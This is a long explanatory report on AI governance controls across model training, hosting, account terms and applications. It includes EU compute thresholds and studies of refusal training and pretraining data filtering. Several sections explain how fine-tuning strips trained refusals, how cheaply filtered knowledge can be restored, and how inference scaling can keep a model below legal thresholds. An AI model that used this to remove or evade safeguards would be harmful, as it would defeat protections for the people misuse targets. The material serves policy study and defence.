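# Where AI Governance Controls Sit: Model Training, Serving Infrastructure, Accounts and Applications

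## From a trained model to its users: who runs what

Companies and governments use AI governance controls to prevent, limit, detect or answer for particular uses of artificial intelligence. Some controls act on a model while its developer is training it. Others act later, in the computers that run the finished model, in the terms on which people get accounts, or in the products that other companies build on the model. Which organisation can apply a control, and how much it knows when it does, depends on how the model reaches the user, which often involves more steps than the user can see.

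### From weights to an answer

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To train one, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until it answers the way the developer wants. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, which do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware and gives the model an input. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do this, whether or not the developer knows.

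*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding application that runs on the user's own machine. The user types an instruction, such as to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The application adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders it may write to. It then sends everything to an application programming interface (API), an address at which one program can send requests to another in a fixed format. The servers behind the API combine this material into a single prompt and add a system message. The server operator controls the content of that message, which outranks everything the application or the user has written. The servers then convert the prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), run the model on them, and turn the resulting tokens back into words. The hardware and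 software that do this work are the serving infrastructure.

The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The application carries out the action, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for another round of inference. Bolin says one instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the user sees a final answer.

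The model produces text, and in most cases the application turns that text into actions. A few tools, such as web search, run on the server instead. When a command runs on the user's machine or connects from it to another computer, the servers behind the API receive only the information about the outcome that the application sends back.

Developers keep changing weights, safety layers and system prompts after a model's release, and the businesses that use the model change the documents and instructions they give it, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *LAAF* (2026), a review of research on accountability for language models. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

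### The actors

This route involves five roles. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The host runs inference for others. An application developer builds a product, such as a coding tool, on someone else's model. A professional customer is a firm or institution that holds an account and uses the model in its business. The user is the person who types the request. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use the term "recipient" for someone outside this chain who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it.

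One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a chatbot, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A cloud company may likewise rent out computers, train its own models and sell finished applications. Other firms fill only one role. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The number of organisations gives some idea of how many parties can stand between a model and its effects, though the search started from 36 large model makers, covers the organisations around them best and misses private deals.

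A single organisation, the developer, trains a model and can answer for the result. But Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that at inference, the organisation serving the model may not be the one that trained it, and the user sending the queries is separate from both.

These parties also know different things. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulated businesses such as banks, reason that model developers know their models' limitations and known failures but not how people will use them. Application developers (Reed and colleagues call them "deployers", which has another meaning in the EU AI Act) adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, and are often smaller and less technically able than the model developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a weakness that someone earlier in the supply chain found. Reed and colleagues conclude that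 no single actor has all the relevant knowledge.

The gap narrows when one company fills several roles. A developer that runs its own chatbot has both its test results and its users' conversations, though it still does not know what users do after they close the chat.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own chatbot. One company trains the model, runs the servers, designs the application and grants the accounts. If something goes wrong, the same company can retrain the model, block the request, change the application or close the account, and it can inspect its own systems without anyone else's permission.

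In the second arrangement, a customer reaches the model through a cloud company. Who runs inference varies, even for one developer's models. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the division of work differs with each.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is the host on Amazon Bedrock, its model service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' requests. The developer can still set conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires that human review be possible for Claude Fable 5 and its two successors. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS therefore keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but does not send them to Anthropic. A customer whose settings forbid this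 cannot call those models unless it obtains an exemption.

The same AWS customer can instead choose Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS's published comparison, Anthropic operates the whole stack for that product and limits how fast a customer may send requests.

Microsoft's version separates the seller from the host more sharply. Customers sign up through Microsoft's Foundry service and pay on their Microsoft bill, but Anthropic runs the inference. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, and Anthropic runs the inference in both, either on Microsoft's infrastructure or on its own. The Fable models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. For non-Anthropic models in its catalogue, Microsoft manages the hosting and processes the requests itself.

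Google designates some outside models "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. By default, Google Cloud logs every request to these models and every answer, and both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to check the logs for abuse.

A developer can try to apply the same rules wherever its models are offered. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the special policies for its most capable models apply on every platform that offers them. But the developer does not necessarily have the same view of requests on each platform. Who can read or refuse a request depends on who operates the servers on that route, which the name on the invoice does not reliably show.

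In the third arrangement, the customer hosts an open-weight model itself, using weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. The customer can run the model on its own machines. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a self-contained appliance on the user's premises, where the user of the infrastructure is also its host. A firm can also rent bare servers and load the weights itself. The server owner then knows who its tenant is but does not handle the requests as a host would. In either case, the customer does not need anyone else to grant it an account for the model, and the developer may never learn that the model was used.

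A user can see the same window on the screen whether OpenAI receives their text or no organisation does. Bolin explains in a post that a user can point Codex CLI at any server that accepts the same format of request. In a summary of that post, ZenML, a software company, lists different settings for a ChatGPT login, for a paid API key and for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Four places for a control

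A governance control is any means of preventing, limiting, detecting or answering for a use of a model. Refusing a request prevents a use. Capping the number of requests limits use, as does restricting a capability to vetted people. Reviewing logs can detect a use. Answering for a use means that someone can establish afterwards what happened and who must explain it or accept liability for it, which usually requires a record made in advance. Controls can sit in four places.

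**Training.** The developer chooses the data and trains the model to help with some requests and decline others. Anything trained into the weights is copied with them, including onto private machines. Some laws also place extra duties on developers whose training computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

**Serving infrastructure.** The host can check each request on its way in and each answer on its way out. It can block them, slow them down or store them for later inspection.

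**Accounts.** Whoever grants access decides who may have it, for what purposes and when it ends. For example, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may write to an account holder about suspicious use and suspend access if it gets no reply. The company hosting the model often manages accounts too, but account rules concern a person or firm and its history, whereas checks in the serving infrastructure examine text.

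**Applications.** The application developer decides which tools the product offers, which actions need the user's approval and what the product records. These choices have limits that a user may not notice. For example, Codex CLI confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment with set permissions. Bolin notes that tools the user adds from other sources run outside the sandbox and must provide their own protections.

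Other writers divide the subject differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides it into three stages, which are training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. It describes developers combining safeguards across all three so that the failure of one safeguard does less damage. Ansari divides the subject by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses data, model, distribution and application layers.

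Batzolis and colleagues also classified the provisions of the EU AI Act and two widely used standards. Provisions that call for evidence, such as logs and reports, cluster in the later layers, while the choices with the largest consequences fall in the earlier ones. They studied documents and did not measure what companies do, but their finding is a reason to keep track of where each control sits. Whoever operates that part of the system can change the control, switch it off or hand over its records.

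### One request, two possible senders

Suppose a company hires a security firm to test its defences. An employee of the firm asks a coding application for help finding security flaws in the company's server. The application sends the request to a model that a cloud company hosts for the model's developer. On another day, a thief who wants the data on that server types the same words into the same application.

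The thief may have opened their own account, or may be using the security firm's, in which case the account records point to an honest firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

The tester is authorised by a contract between the server's owner and the security firm, and afterwards writes a report, while the thief copies the files. The text of their requests doesn't show these differences, and a thief can also claim to have a contract.

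| Actor | Text of the request | Account holder | Authorisation | Later action | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (not hosting) | Only if the host shares it | Only if the host shares it | No | No | Answers it has trained the model to refuse |
| Host | Yes | Yes, but not who is typing | Only what the holder claims or proves | Only what the application sends back | The request, the answer, the account |
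| Application developer | If the product reports to it | Its own customers | Only what the customer claims or proves | Tool calls, if the product reports them | Tools and commands in its product |
| Security firm (professional customer) | If it keeps logs | Yes | Yes, it signed the contract | Its own staff's work, if it supervises them | Staff access; a stolen credential, once it notices |
| User (tester or thief) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Their own conduct |
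| Server's owner (recipient) | No | No | Yes, it gave permission or did not | Traffic that reaches its server | Connections to the server |

The host can refuse the request, but it must take the authorisation on trust or ask for proof. The server's owner could easily confirm or deny the authorisation, but nobody shows the owner the request. Although the host sees the text, it may not recognise misuse. Anthropic reports that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A host that examines each request separately may see a series of ordinary programming questions.

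Who fills each row of the table also depends on the arrangement. If the developer runs its own coding application on its own servers, the first three rows belong to one company, which holds everything the three would have held separately. If the thief downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the thief is also the host. The developer's earlier training choices remain in the weights, and the owner of the server the thief is targeting can still monitor access to it.

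## Controls built in during training

"Control at training" can mean a legal duty that a developer takes on by training a large enough model. It can also mean a tendency to refuse, or a gap in knowledge, that the developer builds into the weights. When someone copies the model, the copy keeps that tendency or gap, but the legal duty stays with the developer.

### Legal duties and the count of operations

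The EU AI Act identifies the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication, and the Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations used in training. A developer can estimate the total from its hardware, starting with the number of chips, or from the model's design. For language models, a standard approximation based on design is six operations per weight per token of training text. A model with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion operations, or about 2.3 × 10^22, which is less than one four-hundredth of the EU threshold.

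The count is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and the generation of private artificial training data. In an example from the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. The developer may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, which uses a larger "parent" model's outputs to teach a smaller model, the developer may also leave out the parent's training. Most of the computation behind the abilities gained this way can therefore be left out of the small model's count. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

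*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains why computation appeals to lawmakers. No developer can train a model without it, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, which gives regulators early notice, and others can in principle check the figure afterwards. The article adds that training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small firms and individual researchers. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, large training runs are also hard to hide because they draw so much power, and governments can restrict access to the chips.

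Verification in practice lags behind the theory. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duties fall on the provider, the organisation that places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission then accepts or rejects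 the argument.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack and theft.

Releasing the weights openly does not remove these duties. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

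President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's main threshold. Companies that ran very large computing clusters also had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both requirements.

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

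EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still shows the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was instead pointing companies to a voluntary code of practice.

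A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given capability about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 model 27 months later with an eighth of the computation, which would put the new model below the threshold. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so models well behind the leaders will increasingly exceed it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. The count leaves out computation at inference, which can make a finished model more capable. These weaknesses support the article's recommendation to use the threshold as a filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely.

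Crossing the threshold does not determine how a model responds to a request for help with a crime. The Act requires the provider to reduce the risk but leaves it much of the choice of method. Two of the available methods act directly on the model's weights.

### Refusal training

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text and picks up facts and skills whether or not they are dangerous. The developer then pairs example requests with the kind of answer it wants, usually help but sometimes a polite refusal. Further training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely.

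Many developers add a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. If the training works, the model also refuses harmful requests that weren't in the training examples, but it may refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) ran a small test of refusal training, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They took chat models they had already trained, each with 1.8 billion parameters, and trained them further to refuse consumer health questions in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and used another model to classify each answer as a refusal or non-refusal.

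The models differed in their pretraining data. The first was trained on the full dataset, the second on a version with whole documents about medicine removed, and the third on a version with only the medical words and phrases removed. The third model refused new health questions about twice as often as the first, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The second model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

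A model refuses a subject more reliably when it has read less about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because the model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than recognising harm. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so this method gives a developer little fine control within a removed subject. The finding is also limited because health questions differ from ordinary requests in topic, while many hard cases, including most questions about computer security, involve harmless and harmful requests on the same topic.

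### Filtering the training data

Refusal training discourages a model from using dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. With filtering, the developer tries to keep the knowledge out by finding and removing text on a chosen subject before pretraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that could bear on weapons, using a published set of questions about related but fairly harmless facts. They filtered the pretraining documents in two steps. First, they had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, and a simple word search passed any document with fewer than two of these terms. This cleared more than 90% of the collection with little computation. Then a small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, read the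 remaining documents and decided which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. In a test where the models could not compare possible answers, those trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on the biology questions. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

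These models were very small by commercial standards. Training each one on 550 billion tokens took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, as in the worked example above, which is far below the EU's main threshold. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss dangerous passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, again with medicine as the stand-in subject. Filtering worked better in the larger models they trained. The largest had 1.8 billion weights, and an unfiltered model could have matched its medical ability after token filtering with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was around one-thirtieth. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject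 closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it receives after training, however thoroughly the training data is searched. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. A model can therefore use facts it never learned if it can search the web or if a user pastes in a document.

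Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic language, which had sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm do not depend on precise knowledge. If so, this would explain why a developer might need both filtering and refusal training.

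### What travels with the weights, and what later training removes

Unlike controls placed anywhere else, both methods work without a host. Refusals built into the weights and gaps in the model's knowledge still apply on a laptop with no internet connection. These may be the only controls the developer of an open-weight model still has after release, since it cannot recall downloaded copies.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and trained refusals do not survive this well. Researchers have reported since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove them, and the finding has held up. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that a model that refuses harmful requests often refuses far fewer of them after fine-tuning on specialist material. A company that adapts a model to its own work may therefore weaken the refusals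 unintentionally, and not notice unless it tests them again.

One explanation is that refusal training changes relatively little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that this training puts a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can then remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new.

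If that is right, removing knowledge from a model should protect it for longer than training it to refuse, because someone has to put the knowledge back. Experiments partly support this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the removed subject and found substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, often far fewer. Fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the competing safeguards.

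In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict it as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) |
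|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.10 million |
| Documents filtered, then knowledge suppressed after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Individual tokens filtered | 0.23 million |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining raised the requirement twentyfold over filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, about a ninth of the size, the increase was only threefold, so the method may work better still in larger models. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned for longer, the model's advantage over token filtering on medical test questions disappeared.

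The barrier looks even lower when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them and did little harm to their performance on other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The researchers also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

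That second estimate assumes the person already has suitable text to train on, and much of the disagreement about filtering concerns this assumption. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model briefly could also do it for longer, but they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The question set and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, even though these covered a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Dangerous material itself should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. The protein study also suggests that access to data matters, since the researchers already had the missing sequences in a standard database. Filtering probably protects best when the removed knowledge is scarce, and adds little when a good collection can easily be downloaded.

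EU law does little to discourage such tampering. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A person could therefore remove a safeguard using hundreds of times less computation than would make them a provider under the AI Act, although other laws may apply to what they do next.

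Controls built in during training are harder to remove when a company keeps the model's weights private. A user who can only send requests cannot retrain the model, though cleverly worded requests may still get past its refusals. If the host offers fine-tuning as a service, it can test the fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it. Ansari concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, but controls on the platform around it can persist.

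### The tester and the thief

The security tester and the thief from the earlier example send the same words to the same model. Neither has changed the weights, so the model's trained refusals are intact. The developer can train the model to detect what the text contains, such as a request to find flaws in a particular server, a mention of a contract or a sign that the user wants to copy files. But because the two texts are identical, the model has no information that distinguishes the tester from the thief.

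The developer therefore has to choose one policy for both. If it trains the model to refuse, the tester loses a useful tool and the thief looks for another. If it trains the model to help, the model also helps the thief. The best policy depends on how many people of each kind send such requests and how much harm an answer could do, and the developer has to estimate both before release.

Filtering material about security flaws out of the training data would make the model equally unhelpful to the tester and the thief. It might also make the model write worse code for everyone else, much as the medical filters reduced some ability in biology. The model could still work with whatever the user pasted into the request, including the server's own code.

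A developer can train a model to act on information from outside it. For example, the server operator might state in the system message that an account belongs to a verified security firm, and the model could have been trained to give such accounts more help. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let a filtered model consult a restricted library only when the model is serving trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then keep the full model for trusted users and give everyone else a version with that part removed. All three arrangements require someone outside the model to check who the user is.

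## The argument that control must extend beyond training

To treat the tester and the thief differently, a developer needs information that becomes available only after training. People who want controls at later stages build on this point and two others:

1. What a model can do depends partly on the computation and tools that people add when they run it.
2. Whether a use is harmful often depends on its context, which the developer cannot know during training.
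3. Deployment brings in more organisations and people whose choices affect the outcome.
4. Control during training is therefore insufficient on its own.

Ansari reaches this conclusion in *Beyond Training*, calling training thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

A control can be insufficient alone and still do more good than any other, so the list does not establish some writers' stronger conclusion that regulators should put deployment first. To rank deployment above training, these writers would also have to show that the worst harms arise when people use models, and that controls on use can prevent or repair those harms in time.

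### Capability added at inference

Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts, and someone runs it 50 times with a reliable way to check each answer. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92% without any further training.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but the same weights produce all of them, so they tend to share gaps in knowledge and mistakes. A 5% success rate can also be an average over easy and hard tasks. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 50 attempts are no better than one. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 50 attempts will solve about half of all the tasks.

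The checker also has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, about two-thirds of the accepted answers in this example will be wrong. But some tasks are easy to check. A programmer can run tests to see whether a program passes, and an intruder soon learns whether an attack on a server has worked.

Inference scaling means spending more computation on each answer. A model can make repeated attempts, or it can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which developers now train models to do well. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that let a model with only 4 billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

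Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, count two other kinds of improvement that do not change the base model. One comes from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. The other comes from restricted assets, such as classified data, that the developer never had and so could not include in its tests.

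### Inference in deployment and inside training

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes two uses of extra computation at inference that call for different responses from regulators. A host or user can use it to answer a request, or a developer can use it to build a model, by running an existing model with a lot of computation on each of many problems and then training on the results.

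When a deployed model uses more computation per answer, someone pays for it every time. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this would reduce the immediate impact of a powerful new model. It would also make stolen or openly released weights somewhat less valuable, because whoever holds them still has to pay to run them. However, a person who wants help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining a chemical weapon, could afford a lot of inference on each.

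The same scaling weakens training thresholds. An earlier version of Ord's analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. The model should then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, which is far above the EU threshold, even though its actual training run used only a tenth of that threshold.

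Lawmakers could also count inference compute toward the thresholds, but Ord points out that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them. If inference counted, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on what each user did with it.

When the developer uses inference during training, it runs that computation once and every later user benefits. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level without search and was far stronger than any human with it.

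Nobody knows how much language models could improve this way. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. If one did, the EU threshold would still apply, since computation used to generate training data counts towards the total. But on Ord's reading, the EU AI Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without regulators or other outsiders knowing. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act does cover systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical duties remain undeveloped.

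Regulators concerned about inference during deployment therefore need to know how people run a model, while those concerned about inference during training have reason to demand disclosure from its developer. In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to "break" governance by training thresholds, but in the October version he softened this to "complicate". The later version also notes that the most capable models will probably still use a great deal of training computation, and can benefit from extra inference too.

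### The "Inference Gap" paper

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes the less cautious view that deployment has "superseded" governance centred on training. The paper identifies three gaps:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can train a model below the threshold and use extra inference to match models above it.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test that allows a fixed amount of inference may miss what the model can do when someone later allows it more.
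- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors cannot inspect reasoning that a company hides, and the reasoning a model does display may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The main example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. It matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, so a model below the threshold can compete with a leading one. Inference alone doesn't explain this result, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train R1 to reason, which put part of the improvement in the weights.

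Caparelli Piochi proposes a remedy for each gap. Providers would declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can request, test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and log the full reasoning in high-risk applications. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference computation. This requirement helps with outdated evaluations, but not with a model that falls below the threshold and so escapes the stricter duties.

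The gaps widen when a model acts as an agent, because it can reason at length in every round of a task. In Caparelli Piochi's example, a model scores below the danger level in a single-call test of hacking ability. But given a tool for running code and access to newly published security flaws, the same model can look for weaknesses, try an attack and adjust.

### A stricter threshold under the same pressure

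How much inference scaling matters depends partly on where the threshold is set. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose much lower thresholds than the EU's in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI fears that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, led by the US and China, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed approval.

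Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms will make future models more capable at the same scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares their proposal with others, three of which would ban training above a limit of either 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which leaves room for inference scaling. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla used published benchmark results to test how much room it leaves. Ruiloba Portilla did this work on a MIRI fellowship, mentored by a co-author of the agreement, but the analysis does not represent MIRI's views.

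Scores rose as models used more tokens, then levelled off. Models trained with more computation scored higher at any given number of tokens. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with around 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training computation by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

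Either figure is close to Ord's rule of thumb, which also implies about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. The sources disagree about how far inference can keep substituting for training. At a constant rate, someone could make up a thousandfold shortfall in training with roughly 4,000 to 16,000 times the inference, as in Ord's example. The levelling-off that Ruiloba Portilla describes suggests that a model's performance would usually stall before then. But models have generally become able to make good use of more tokens, so a limit that is safe now may need to be lowered later.

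The analysis covers single runs of a benchmark and leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, as in the 50-attempt example, so it gives little reassurance about tasks such as hacking, where checking is easy. Ruiloba Portilla also finds the use of inference inside training harder to dismiss, because the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of ability has fallen by a median of 73 times a year. That makes it much cheaper to generate worked solutions as training data.

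### Context that the model does not have

Even if regulators could measure a model's abilities perfectly, they would not know which uses were harmful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. A phishing email may tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they should open an attachment. The only malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To stop the model writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it writing ordinary work emails too.

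The essay describes the same pattern in disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so a model that refused every request for a falsehood would still be useful to them. The essay cites social media research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, close to the attack's target. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think it is easier to investigate an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives.

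Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Intimate images of adults are different because a model cannot detect whether the person consented. Developers can still refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because it burdens honest users much less than a ban on emails would.

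Given that concession, the choice depends on trade-offs, as it did with the tester and the thief. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* concludes that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on large language models, by contrast, typically considers dangers not tied to any one application.

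### More people who can change the outcome

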